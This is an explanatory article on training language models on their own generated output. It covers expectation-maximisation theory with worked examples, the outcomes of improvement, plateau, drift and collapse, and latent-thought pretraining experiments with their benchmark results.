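# Training language models on their own inferred thoughts: expectation-maximisation, and when repeated self-training improves a model or degrades it

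## Training a language model on its own output, round after round

In self-training, a language model produces text and its developers then train a model on that text, often repeating the process for several rounds. The text can be solutions to exam problems, computer programs, or the reasoning that might lie behind a passage a person wrote. Training on inferred reasoning is a form of expectation-maximisation, a statistical method for learning from data whose causes are hidden. The model infers the unwritten reasoning, then learns from the passage and the reasoning together. Some models become markedly better at mathematics or programming through self-training. Others stop improving after a few rounds, and some get worse. In one experiment, the model ended up giving nearly the same answer to every question.

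### Language models, sampling and training

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model then gives a probability to every token that might come next. After "The capital of Germany is", to take an example from *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026), a model should give "Berlin" the highest probability, "Bonn" a much smaller one and "Paris" one smaller still. Multiplying the next-token probabilities along a passage gives the probability of the whole passage:

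p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". These probabilities measure how typical text is, and they reflect truth only to the extent that true statements are also common. High probability means "typical, not correct" (*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, 2026).

To produce text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text so far, and runs the model again. This is called sampling, and two samples from the same prompt usually differ. Two settings change how tokens are drawn without changing the model. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards tokens that were already likely, while a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Truncation removes the least likely tokens from the draw.

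Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, so that it assigns more probability to the token that comes next in a training text. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the average negative logarithm of that probability, and lower is better. The procedure is the same whoever or whatever wrote the text, so a model's own output can be used directly as training text.

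Developers first pretrain a model on a large, general body of text, mostly from the web. They then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Reinforcement learning is a further stage in which the model samples outputs, something scores them, and training raises the probability of the high-scoring ones.

Chain-of-thought reasoning is working that a model writes out before it answers. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a problem in which two consecutive perfect squares differ by 35 and the reader must find the greater. A model can answer at once, or it can first write that (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1, so n is 17 and the greater square is 18² = 324. Text that a model generated for use in training is called synthetic data, and chains of thought are among the most common kinds.

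### Why developers want generated text

The main motive for training a model on its own output is that computing power is growing faster than the supply of human-written text. Larger training runs need more data to make good use of the compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the text on the web grows by 3% a year, while the computing power spent on pretraining grows fourfold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, gives a higher figure for compute, estimating that the amount used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

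How close the limit is depends on what counts as usable text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the effective stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected models to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, with 80% confidence. In 2022, they had forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They changed to a later date because carefully filtered web pages train models better than curated collections do, and because a model can read the same text several times without much harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a much smaller stock of high-quality text, about 10 trillion tokens, and describes training sets as already approaching it. This figure is close to the estimate Villalobos and colleagues abandoned. The shortage is real, but its expected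 date could change again.

Training on the same text repeatedly is the obvious response to the shortage, but it helps only up to a point. Kim and colleagues trained models of 300 million parameters on a fixed 200 million tokens. Repetition at first lowered the loss on unseen text, but after enough passes the loss rose because the models had begun to fit quirks of the training set. A much stronger penalty on large parameter values, about 30 times the usual setting, delayed this rise and let larger models keep gaining from the same data. Synthetic data is therefore one of several ways to deal with the shortage.

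Human judgement is scarce too. *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) cites one mathematics dataset for which people had to label about 800,000 individual reasoning steps. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), adds that human feedback may become less informative as models approach or pass human ability in a subject. Both shortages would matter less if a model could produce its own training material.

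### The loop, and what stays real in it

Most versions of the loop have the same three steps. The current model generates candidate text. Some procedure then selects among the candidates or gives some more weight than others. Finally, the developers train either the latest model or the original one on the result, and the next round begins. The verifier, which accepts, rejects or scores the candidates, may be an answer key, a program, a person, another model or the model itself. Some loops have no verifier and use every candidate for training.

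The versions differ most in how much of the training material comes from outside the model. The problem about squares can illustrate all three main cases.

In one case the human text stays, and the model generates only the thoughts behind it. Suppose a web page states without explanation that 324 is the greater of two consecutive squares that differ by 35. The model writes the missing algebra, and the next model trains on the algebra and the original sentence together. Even if the inferred thought is poor, the next model still trains on a sentence that a person wrote. Ruan and colleagues use this method, and a later section explains their algorithm.

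In another case, the question and its correct answer stay fixed, and the model generates the reasoning that connects them. It attempts the problem several times, and the procedure discards every attempt that does not reach 324. Sick and colleagues trace early work on self-training language models largely to this arrangement. Checking the final answer removes attempts with wrong results, but it keeps bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one.

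A model can also generate the questions it trains on. Sick and colleagues gave a model only topic names, such as "Abstract Algebra", and for each topic it wrote a question, a worked solution and an answer. It then had to reach the same answer twice more without seeing its earlier solution, once from the original question and once from a paraphrase. The procedure dropped the question if either attempt failed. It also dropped questions that the model in training already got right on every attempt, since there was little left to learn from them. During training, one copy of the model saw only the question and learned to match the token probabilities of a second, slowly updated copy that also saw the generated solution. On one test, training with both filters switched off still gained 5.2 points, about half of the full method's 10.2. The filters check whether answers are stable, so a mistake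 that the model makes every time passes through them, as Sick and colleagues acknowledge.

Some loops fall between these cases, using human-written questions without known answers and treating the model's most frequent answer as correct. A loop in which the model generates all the text may still use an external check, such as running generated programs to see whether they work. The important difference between loops is how much outside information they use, meaning anything in a round that the current model did not produce: human text, known answers, or the result of a check that does not use the model to judge the output.

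### Four outcomes

Every self-training loop raises some score, which may be the probability of the training text, the share of samples that a verifier accepts, or the share that agree with the majority. Developers, however, care about performance on held-out tests, whose problems were never used in training and whose answers come from an independent source. The loop's score and held-out performance usually rise together at first but can later diverge, so developers need to plot at least these two measures to tell whether the loop is improving the model.

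In the simple case, held-out performance improves from round to round. In the experiment by Sick and colleagues, a small Gemma model from Google started at 37.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. It scored 43.1% after three rounds and 47.7% after seven.

Scores sometimes rise and then plateau. The same Gemma model scored 46.2% after both twelve and twenty rounds. Repeated runs varied with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so the dip from 47.7% is too small to count as a decline. *FormulaSPIN* (2026), which trains a model to turn plain requests into spreadsheet formulas, has a clearer example. On a benchmark from outside its training domain, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 69.1% over the first four rounds, then went to 68.9% and 69.2%. The paper's proposed explanation is that the generated formulas had become about as good as the model could make them, which left little for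 the next model to learn.

Drift is movement away from the true distribution of text, or from the task the developers intended, and the loop's own score may not show it. Performance on held-out problems rises and then falls, while the score keeps rising. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) recorded this pattern in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. They had a model of 7 billion parameters answer each competition problem 32 times, and rewarded the answers that agreed with the majority. Each training step was in effect a very short round, with new samples and a new vote. Accuracy on held-out competitions at first improved about as fast as in a comparison run that used the real answers. It peaked at around 400 to 600 steps, then dropped sharply just as the reward for agreement jumped, so the model's own reward gave no sign of when to stop. The comparison run kept improving. On two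 other sets of training problems, the method at its peak matched training with real answers, so the early gains were not due to chance.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found the same rise and fall across five ways of letting a model score itself. Even with settings tuned for stability, the decline came at around 1,000 steps. Shafayat and colleagues suggest keeping a small set of problems with known answers and stopping training when accuracy on those begins to fall. This works, but it requires some of the human labels that the method was meant to avoid. Sick and colleagues list a stopping rule that needs no labels as a direction for future work.

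Model collapse is the loss of rare content, then of variety, and finally of quality. It is easy to miss early on because average quality still looks healthy when variety starts to fall. Signs of lost content appear in *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), where a model trained repeatedly on its own rewritings of passages. In the settings where performance fell, the rewritings had also been getting shorter. Length is a crude measure of information, but the paper's proposed remedy, keeping the original passage in the training data, is consistent with a loss of content.

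Shafayat and colleagues and He and colleagues also use "collapse" for the fall in accuracy that is called drift here. Drift and collapse can occur in the same run. By the end of the majority-vote experiment, the model was writing what looked like random tokens followed by a stock final answer that hardly depended on the question, and its samples agreed almost perfectly. A model that has only drifted can still write varied and fluent text, but the text serves the wrong goal.

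### The puzzle

Some models improve when trained on their own output, even without a verifier, although a simple argument suggests they should not. Suppose a model with distribution p generates samples, and a new model q trains to give those samples the highest possible probability. With unlimited samples the best q is p itself, and with fewer samples q equals p plus some sampling error. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) proves that one round of retraining cannot bring a model's estimate closer to the true distribution unless the round includes fresh information from that distribution. Ruan and colleagues say of their own method that it is unclear why a model should gain from thoughts it generated itself. But Kim and colleagues trained a new model on the output of an older one of identical design and found that its loss went down. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple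 Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, had a model of 30 billion parameters write one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems, then fine-tuned it on those solutions without checking whether they worked. Its success rate on a separate programming benchmark rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. They drew the samples at an altered temperature and with truncation, so the model was not copying itself exactly, but changing the temperature of the original model without retraining never took it above 43.5%.

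## Expectation-maximisation and what it guarantees

The argument that a model cannot learn from its own samples assumes that the model generated everything it trains on. Expectation-maximisation (EM) instead applies when part of the data is real and the rest is missing. Statisticians had worked out several versions of it for particular problems before Dempster, Laird and Rubin named it and gave it a general form in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm* (1977).

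Their first example comes from genetics. A sample of 197 animals falls into four categories, with counts of 125, 18, 20 and 34, and a genetic model gives the probability of each category in terms of one unknown number, π. The first category combines two kinds of animal that nobody counted separately, one with probability 1/2 and the other with probability π/4. With separate counts, estimating π would take one line of arithmetic. Without them, EM starts from a guess, such as π = 0.5. The two kinds would then occur in the ratio 4 to 1, so the 125 animals should divide into about 100 and 25. Treating these as real counts gives a new estimate, π = (25 + 34) / (25 + 34 + 18 + 20) = 0.608. EM then uses this estimate to divide the 125 again and re-estimate π. Repeating these steps gives 0.624, then 0.626, and the estimates settle at 0.6268.

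Dividing the 125 is the E-step, and re-estimating π is the M-step. With a language model, the observed data are passages of text, x, and the missing data are the latent thoughts behind them, z. The model gives each thought a prior probability p(z), and gives the text a probability p(x | z) once the thought is in place. The probability of the text alone is a sum over every thought that could have led to it:

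p(x) = Σ_z p(z) · p(x | z)

Statisticians call this quantity the likelihood when they treat it as a function of the model's parameters, θ. EM searches for parameters that make it high. The E-step computes the posterior p(z | x) under the current parameters. The M-step then finds new parameters that maximise the average of log p(x, z), the log-probability of text and thought together, with each thought weighted by its posterior probability from the E-step.

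### Why an exact round cannot lower the likelihood

The proof starts from a basic rule of probability, p(x, z) = p(x) · p(z | x). Dividing gives p(x) = p(x, z) / p(z | x), which holds for every thought z that is possible given the text. Now take any distribution over those thoughts, q(z | x), which may be the true posterior or a poor guess at it. Taking logarithms, then adding and subtracting log q(z | x), gives

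log p(x) = log [p(x, z) / q(z | x)] + log [q(z | x) / p(z | x)]

The left-hand side does not depend on z, so averaging both sides over thoughts drawn from q leaves it unchanged:

log p(x) = E_q[log p(x, z) − log q(z | x)] + KL(q(z | x) || p(z | x))

The first term on the right is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q is from the true posterior. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. This follows because the logarithm is concave, so the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, and −KL = E_q[log (p/q)] ≤ log E_q[p/q] ≤ log 1 = 0. The ELBO therefore never exceeds log p(x), and equals it exactly when q is the true posterior.

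An exact E-step sets q to the posterior under the old parameters, so the ELBO rises to meet the log-likelihood. The M-step then holds q fixed and picks new parameters with an ELBO at least as high. The new log-likelihood is the new ELBO plus a KL term that cannot be negative. In one line:

log p_new(x) ≥ ELBO(q, θ_new) ≥ ELBO(q, θ_old) = log p_old(x)

For a whole corpus, the same argument applies to the sum over passages, each with its own q.

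Dempster and colleagues proved the result by splitting the log-likelihood a little differently. *A View of the EM Algorithm that Justifies Incremental, Sparse, and Other Variants* (Neal and Hinton, 1998) introduced the version with a single bound and showed that both steps maximise the same function, the E-step over q and the M-step over the parameters. This makes it easier to see what happens when either step is incomplete.

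### Two thoughts behind one sentence

Suppose only two thoughts could lie behind a sentence. Thought A has a prior of 0.2 and gives the sentence a probability of 0.9. Thought B has a prior of 0.8 but gives the sentence a probability of only 0.3. The likelihood of the sentence is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. A contributes 0.18, so its posterior is 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 0.43.

If training changes only the prior, the M-step has a simple answer: the new prior equals the old posterior. Repeating this gives:

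| Rounds completed | Prior of A | Odds of A to B | Likelihood of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 2.25 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 6.75 | 0.82 |

The odds triple each round because A gives the sentence three times the probability that B does. The likelihood approaches 0.9 but cannot exceed it, because even under A there is a 10% chance of some other sentence. In the first round the log-likelihood rises by 0.28. Of this, 0.13 comes from the M-step raising the ELBO. The other 0.15 is the KL divergence between the old posterior and the new model's posterior, which the next E-step reduces to zero.

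If the model instead samples thoughts without the sentence in its prompt, it produces A a fifth of the time, and training the prior on those samples leaves A at 0.2 on average, however many rounds follow. EM moves the prior because it compares each thought with a sentence that the model did not write. This explains part of the puzzle about self-training, since the model produces the thoughts but the weight on each one depends on outside information. However, the figures of 0.9 and 0.3 are the model's own estimates, and the calculation would run the same way if they were wrong.

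With many sentences, the new prior is the average of their posteriors, so A need not approach certainty. *The EM Algorithm* (Collins, 1997) gives such an example, in which every part of the model is unknown. A person repeatedly picks one of two coins and tosses it three times, and an observer sees the tosses but not which coin was used. The data are three heads, three tails, three heads, three tails. Collins starts by assuming that one coin lands heads 30% of the time and the other 60%, with the first chosen 30% of the time. After three rounds, EM has converged to one coin that always lands tails and one that always lands heads, each chosen half the time.

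### What the guarantee does not cover

EM never lowers the likelihood, but it can stop improving it before reaching the best achievable value. Suppose Collins had started with two identical fair coins. Each set of tosses would then be equally probable under either coin, so the E-step would give the same posterior every time, and the M-step would return the same two fair coins. The model would keep giving each observed set of tosses a probability of 1/8, although 1/2 is achievable.

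*On the convergence properties of the EM algorithm* (Wu, 1983) shows that, under conditions that many practical problems meet, EM approaches stationary points, where the slope of the likelihood is zero. If the likelihood has only one peak and a further smoothness condition holds, EM finds that peak. Otherwise the starting point matters, as an example in *Parameter Convergence for EM and MM Algorithms* (Vaida, 2005) shows. The example estimates a correlation from twelve pairs of measurements, eight of them incomplete. EM converges to 0.58 from any positive starting value and to −0.58, which fits equally well, from any negative one. If it starts at exactly zero, it stays there, at a saddle point with a lower likelihood than either. Vaida also notes that EM can converge to a local minimum, although this is rare.

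The theorem also doesn't cover text outside the training set. In the two-thought example, three rounds on one sentence raise A's prior to 0.87. Suppose a second sentence, absent from training, has probability 0.1 under A and 0.6 under B. The model's probability for this second sentence falls from 0.50 to 0.16 over the three rounds. The proof is still correct, because it concerns only the first sentence. Dempster and colleagues describe a partial remedy, which is to add a term to the M-step that favours some parameter values in advance. The log-likelihood plus that term then cannot fall. Kim and colleagues' strong penalty on large parameter values can be read as a term of this kind, though it only limits overfitting and doesn't rule it out.

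The inferred thoughts need not be true. If two thoughts predict the text equally well, each round multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the odds between them stay where the prior set them. For example, a correct derivation and a mistaken one may predict "the greater square is 324" equally well. If the mistaken one predicts the wording slightly better, EM will come to favour it. Dempster and colleagues discuss the same problem in factor analysis, a method that explains many measurements by a few hidden factors. The observed data fix the factors only up to a rotation, so a continuous range of answers fits the data equally well. EM stops at one of them, and more rounds do not help.

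The guarantee also puts no limit on how many rounds are needed. Dempster and colleagues showed that the speed near the end depends on how much information is missing. In the genetics example little is missing, so each round reduces the remaining error to about 13% of its previous size. In the two-thought example, if A predicted the sentence with probability 0.9 and B with 0.8, the odds would grow by only an eighth per round, and A would need 28 rounds instead of three to get from 0.2 to 0.87. Developers of language models can usually run only a few rounds, so they may stop well before reaching even a local optimum.

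### Sampled thoughts and approximate posteriors

An exact E-step requires the probability of every possible thought. A language model's thought is a string of text that may run to thousands of tokens, and there are too many such strings to sum over, so developers sample some of them instead.

Monte Carlo EM replaces the average over the posterior with an average over samples from it. This keeps the target correct but adds noise. In the two-thought example, where A has a true posterior probability of 0.43, ten samples would contain 4.3 copies of A on average. About 3% of the time they would contain one copy or none, and a prior trained on them would give A a probability below 0.2, lowering the likelihood. With many passages, such errors largely cancel, provided the thoughts are sampled from the posterior.

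Delyon, Lavielle and Moulines (1999), in *Convergence of a Stochastic Approximation Version of the EM Algorithm*, introduced a version of EM that reuses earlier samples. It keeps a running average of the statistics that the M-step needs, and each new batch of samples moves the average by less than the last, so the noise gradually shrinks. Gruffaz, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Approximation with Biased MCMC for Expectation Maximization*, studied what happens when the sampler is also biased. They proved that the procedure ends up near a stationary point, at a distance that shrinks to zero as the bias does. Their proof assumes a smooth model whose M-step has an exact solution, which a neural network lacks. The result still separates two kinds of error that are easy to confuse, because drawing more samples reduces noise but doesn't correct a bias in the distribution they come from.

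Bias is probably the more serious problem for language models. A model that reads a passage and writes the reasoning behind it is sampling from a distribution q(z | x), which need not match the posterior implied by the model's own prior and predictions of the text. Variational EM allows this mismatch. It restricts q to distributions that are practical to compute, picks the best of these in the E-step, and runs the M-step as before. *A view of Estimation of Distribution Algorithms through the lens of Expectation-Maximization* (2019) treats exact, Monte Carlo and variational EM as alternating steps on the same bound. If both steps of variational EM are carried out properly, the bound still cannot fall, but the likelihood can.

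Gunawardana and Byrne (2005), in *Convergence Theorems for Generalized Alternating Minimization Procedures*, show this with a coin tossed twice. The observer learns only that the two results matched, so the hidden fact is whether both were heads or both tails. If the coin lands heads with probability θ, the likelihood is θ² + (1 − θ)². Starting at θ = 0.3, the true posterior probability of two heads is 0.155, and exact EM would move θ down to that value and eventually to zero, where the likelihood is 1. Gunawardana and Byrne then require q to give two heads a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The closest allowed value is 0.4, so the M-step sets θ to 0.4 and the procedure stops. The likelihood falls from 0.58 to 0.52, but the ELBO rises because the M-step moves the model towards a posterior that q can represent. They prove more generally that, except in degenerate cases, variational EM stops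 at points that are not stationary points of the likelihood.

An extreme approximation keeps only the single most probable thought for each passage. *EM algorithm and variants* (2011), a tutorial, warns that such winner-take-all methods search a reduced space that may not contain the best solution. In the first round of the two-thought example, B has the higher posterior, 0.57 against 0.43, so the M-step trains on B alone and A's prior drops to zero. The ELBO rises from log 0.24 to log 0.30, while the likelihood falls from 0.42 to 0.30. A can never return, although it explained the sentence better. A developer who samples one thought per passage does not face quite this problem, since A would still appear 43% of the time.

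*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies variational EM to questions with known answers. A separate copy of the model, trained to write reasoning with the answer in its prompt, serves as q. Sampling several chains of reasoning per question and combining them with importance weights gives a tighter bound than sampling one. But the exact weights multiply together probability ratios for thousands of tokens, which makes them extremely noisy. Zhou and colleagues replace the ratio for a whole chain with its geometric mean per token, which adds some bias but is more stable. The monotonicity theorem no longer covers this method, so whether it improves the model has to be tested. In experiments, the method improved on strong baselines across mathematics, programming and science benchmarks.

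### Incomplete training, restarts and new text

Nobody trains a language model to the exact maximum of the M-step. This departure from EM is the easiest to deal with, because the proof only needs the M-step's objective to increase. Dempster and colleagues called any procedure that does not lower this objective a generalised EM algorithm, even if it does not reach the maximum. As Collins explains, Wu found this definition flawed because it also includes an algorithm that never changes the parameters. Progress requires the objective to rise strictly whenever the model is not already at a stationary point, and Wu's convergence results add further conditions.

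Many self-training loops restart each round from the original base model rather than the latest one. The starting point would make no difference if training always found the maximum in the M-step. With limited training it matters, because the proof compares the new model with the one that produced the thoughts, so a restarted model counts as an improvement only once it surpasses that model. Developers can check this by holding the sampled thoughts and their weights fixed and comparing the average log-probability that each model gives to the text and thoughts together. If the new model scores lower, the round does not qualify as generalised EM. If it scores higher, the likelihood is guaranteed to have risen only if the thoughts represented the true posterior.

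The corpus may also change between rounds, in which case the theorem cannot be used to compare the two likelihoods, because they are computed on different data. Neal and Hinton's incremental EM covers a related case, in which the corpus is fixed but each E-step updates the thoughts for only one block of it. This can be faster, since the parameters start to improve before the E-step has covered the whole corpus. In their experiment with a mixture model, it converged about twice as fast as standard EM. The likelihood can fall along the way, but Gunawardana and Byrne proved that incremental EM still reaches stationary points of the likelihood under mild assumptions.

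However, incremental EM depends on keeping the old blocks. A loop that discards them for fresh text is closer to online EM, which *Fast Incremental Expectation Maximization for finite-sum optimization* (2020) relates to stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks on small batches. If every batch comes from the same source, each gives a noisy estimate of how to improve the model on the whole source, and the model tends to improve over many updates, though not necessarily at each one. If the developers change the source, or the model's own scores decide which passages enter the next round, the training objective also changes.

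### Wake-sleep

Variational EM leaves open how to obtain a good approximate posterior. Hinton, Dayan and colleagues (1995), in *The "Wake-Sleep" Algorithm for Unsupervised Neural Networks*, proposed a method that uses the model's own samples. A generative network produces data from hidden causes, and a recognition network infers hidden causes from data. In the wake phase, the recognition network infers causes for real data, and the generative network trains on the causes and data together. In the sleep phase, the generative network generates both causes and data, and the recognition network trains to recover the causes from the data. Because the causes of generated data are known, the sleep phase doesn't require computing a posterior.

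In the two-thought example, 100 samples from the generative network would on average include the sentence 42 times, 18 times generated from A and 24 times from B. A recognition network trained on these would learn to answer "A" with probability 18/42 = 0.43, which is the exact posterior. A model will almost never reproduce a given real passage by chance, so the recognition network has to generalise from invented passages to real ones. It is likely to do worst on real text that differs most from what the generative network currently writes. The sleep phase also minimises KL(p || q) on invented data, whereas the variational E-step minimises KL(q || p) on real data. *Toward a 'Standard Model' of Machine Learning* (2021) classes wake-sleep as an approximation to EM, but wake-sleep lacks EM's guarantee that each round raises a common bound.

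Wake-sleep uses invented data only to train the recognition network, and always trains the generative network on real data. If a single language model plays both roles, training it to explain invented passages also changes the parameters it uses to write. Zhou and colleagues keep two sets of parameters. They train their approximate posterior on reasoning that the main model wrote from the question alone, giving more weight to reasoning that leads to a correct answer more often. The questions and answers are real, and the model generates only the reasoning.

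## Latent thoughts: the unwritten reasoning behind a text

Expectation-maximisation does not specify what the hidden data are. In the genetics example, they were two unrecorded counts. Ruan and colleagues treat the thinking behind a piece of writing as the hidden data. They view web text as the compressed result of a much longer thought process, which a careful reader partly reconstructs. Their example is a remark by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that GPT-4 is "humanity's butterfly". The remark makes sense only to someone who knows that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a vast amount of human writing, knows how caterpillars become butterflies, and sees the likeness.

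A latent thought is a written guess at this missing material, which may be background knowledge, reasoning steps, or both. An ordinary language model learns only p(x), the distribution of the text x. A latent thought model learns the joint distribution of the thought z and the text, p(z, x) = p(z) · p(x | z), and an approximate posterior q(z | x). Because the thoughts are written in natural language, a pretrained model already has a reasonable prior over them, and the method needs no new kind of network.

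### One network for both directions

Ruan and colleagues split each document at sentence boundaries into chunks of random length, averaging about eight sentences. Each chunk gets one thought, inferred from that chunk and the three before it. They then place the thought before or after its chunk in the training text, with equal probability.

If the thought z comes before the chunk x, ordinary next-token training raises log p(z | c) + log p(x | z, c), where c is the earlier text. This sum equals log p(z, x | c), so the network learns the joint model. If the thought comes after the chunk, training on the thought's tokens raises log q(z | x, c), so the network learns the approximate posterior. A special marker at the start of each thought shows whether it comes before or after the chunk, and two more markers show where the thought begins and ends.

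After training, the marker determines which task the model performs. With the prior marker, the model writes a thought before the next passage exists, as it must when answering a question. With the posterior marker, it writes a thought that explains an existing passage, which lets it supply its own thoughts in later rounds of training.

Both modes learn from the same pairs of thoughts and chunks, so in a perfectly trained network they would agree. A perfectly trained joint model would also reproduce the distribution of human text exactly, even if the thoughts were nonsense, and so would a perfect ordinary model trained without thoughts. Good thoughts can help only because data and model size are limited, by making text easier to learn from a small sample, and experiments are needed to show whether they do.

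### Training on a teacher's thoughts

Ruan and colleagues first tested the format with thoughts from a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They continued pretraining TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model with no special training in mathematics, on 480 million tokens from FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. They gave GPT-4o-mini each chunk and the text before it, and asked it to supply "the missing background knowledge and the reasoning traces underlying each claim". It wrote about 2.3 tokens of thought for every token of text, so the training budget of 8 billion tokens covered about five passes over the text and thoughts together.

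Four comparison runs had the same budget. The first repeated the 480 million tokens about 16 times. The second used 8 billion different tokens of FineMath, about 17 times as much human text. The third used GPT-4o-mini paraphrases in four plain styles, and the fourth used GPT-4o-mini paraphrases with detailed reasoning worked into the text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (school word problems) and the science and mathematics part of MMLU, where guessing scores about 25%. The last two rows are variants of the main method.

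| Training data or variant | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated raw text | 5.74 | 5.76 | 27.31 |
| Fresh raw text | 11.18 | 13.27 | 30.63 |
| Paraphrases | 11.06 | 12.43 | 31.40 |
| Paraphrases with reasoning | 19.36 | 21.08 | 34.51 |
| Latent thoughts | 25.38 | 33.59 | 35.87 |
| Thoughts mixed with unrelated chunks | 22.38 | 20.17 | 33.33 |
| Latent thoughts, tested with reasoning as plain text | 20.34 | 22.97 | 31.78 |

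The model trained on latent thoughts outperformed even the run with 17 times as much human text. However, GPT-4o-mini is far better at mathematics than TinyLlama, and the thoughts it writes contain some of that knowledge. Paraphrases with reasoning are a fairer comparison because GPT-4o-mini wrote them too. The latent thought model scored 6.0 points higher than the paraphrase model on MATH and 12.5 higher on GSM8K, but only 1.4 higher on MMLU-STEM. The worked examples in the test prompts were in GPT-4o-mini's style, which might have favoured the latent thought model, but its lead grew when Ruan and colleagues used standard examples from earlier research instead.

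The first variant removed the markers separating thoughts from text and mixed the thoughts with randomly chosen chunks. Ruan and colleagues conclude that the gains come mainly from the latent design, not merely from the quality of the thoughts. The GSM8K result supports this, since the variant scored below paraphrases with reasoning. The MATH result supports it less, because the variant kept 16.6 of the 19.6 points that latent thoughts gained over repeated raw text. Most of that gain therefore came from having GPT-4o-mini's reasoning in the training data at all. The variant also changed both the markers and the pairing, so it is unclear which matters more.

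The second variant used the same training. At test time, Ruan and colleagues presented the reasoning in the worked examples as plain text and stopped the model from producing its thought markers. Scores fell by 5 points on MATH and by more than 10 on GSM8K. The model had evidently learned to do its best reasoning between the markers. This is a reason to use the markers with a model trained on them, but it does not show that a model trained without them would reason worse.

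The later *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) obtained large gains with a simpler format, which placed each thought after the whole document and used no coin flip. Two models of 8 billion parameters were trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. The model trained with thoughts scored 50.1% on GSM8K and 21.8% on MATH, compared with 19.2% and 9.1% for the model trained without them, although it had read only about a third as many documents. A thought that follows a document cannot help the model predict that document, so the benefit must have come from learning to produce the thoughts. This fits the MATH result for the mixed version. The thoughts again came from another capable model, but a stronger teacher was not always better. In a smaller experiment, replacing a thought-writer of 7 billion parameters with one of 1.5 billion improved the student's scores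 on six of eight tests.

The theory is about whether thoughts help a model predict human text, which test scores do not measure. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, measured this on ordinary web pages. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of human text, with thoughts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With 32 thoughts inserted into each document, the loss on unseen pages was as low as they would expect from 1.80 times as much human text, compared with 1.48 times for 32 paraphrases per document. According to the same paper, Ruan and colleagues had seen no such improvement in loss on mathematical pages.

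The teacher was again stronger than the student, which worried Kim and colleagues more for thoughts than for paraphrases, so they repeated the test with a student five times larger. If the gains came only from the teacher's superiority, they should have shrunk, but they grew. This makes pure imitation of the teacher a less likely explanation, though it doesn't show that a model could do as well with its own thoughts.

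### Paraphrases and copies

A paraphrase repeats what the author wrote and does not supply what the author left out, so it is not a latent thought in the intended sense. The formula p(z) · p(x | z) still allows it, because z can be any string. A paraphrase can even provide some of the benefit of a latent thought. In the experiment on web pages, Kim and colleagues joined eight paraphrases to each original document. Placing them before the original gave a slightly lower loss than placing them after it. They suspect this is because a paraphrase usually drops detail, so a model that has to produce the original from it must learn to fill in what is missing.

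A thought that copies the coming passage word for word saves nothing overall, because the model must predict the thought as well as the passage. Suppose an ordinary model gives a sentence a probability of 1 in 1,024, or 2⁻¹⁰. Encoding the sentence then takes 10 bits, one for each halving of the probability. If a thought copies the sentence first, the sentence becomes perfectly predictable and takes 0 bits. But the model can predict the copy no better than it could predict the original sentence, so the thought takes 10 bits and the total is unchanged.

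Now suppose that a real derivation raises the probability of the sentence to 1 in 4, a cost of 2 bits. Any one wording of the derivation is very improbable in advance, say 2⁻²⁰, so thought and sentence seem to cost 22 bits together. But a derivation can have many wordings. If 2¹⁴ of them work equally well, together they give the sentence a probability of

2¹⁴ × 2⁻²⁰ × 2⁻² = 2⁻⁸

This takes 8 bits, 2 fewer than without thoughts. The evidence lower bound gives the same total because its term −log q(z | x) offsets 14 bits when q spreads evenly over the wordings. *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (2016) explains this reduction in terms of data compression. The choice among equivalent codes can itself carry information, so the bits that specify it should not count towards the length of the message. A word-for-word copy has only one wording, so it gets no reduction.

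*Fixing a Broken ELBO* (Alemi, Poole and colleagues, 2017) splits the evidence lower bound into two quantities, rate and distortion. The rate is the number of bits needed to encode the thought, minus the bits recovered in decoding. The distortion is the number of bits then needed to encode the text given the thought. The bound is the negative of their sum. A model whose thoughts copy the text has a high rate and no distortion, while a model that ignores its thoughts has zero rate and high distortion. If the model is flexible enough, both extremes reach the same bound, as does everything between them. A good bound therefore doesn't guarantee that the thoughts are useful.

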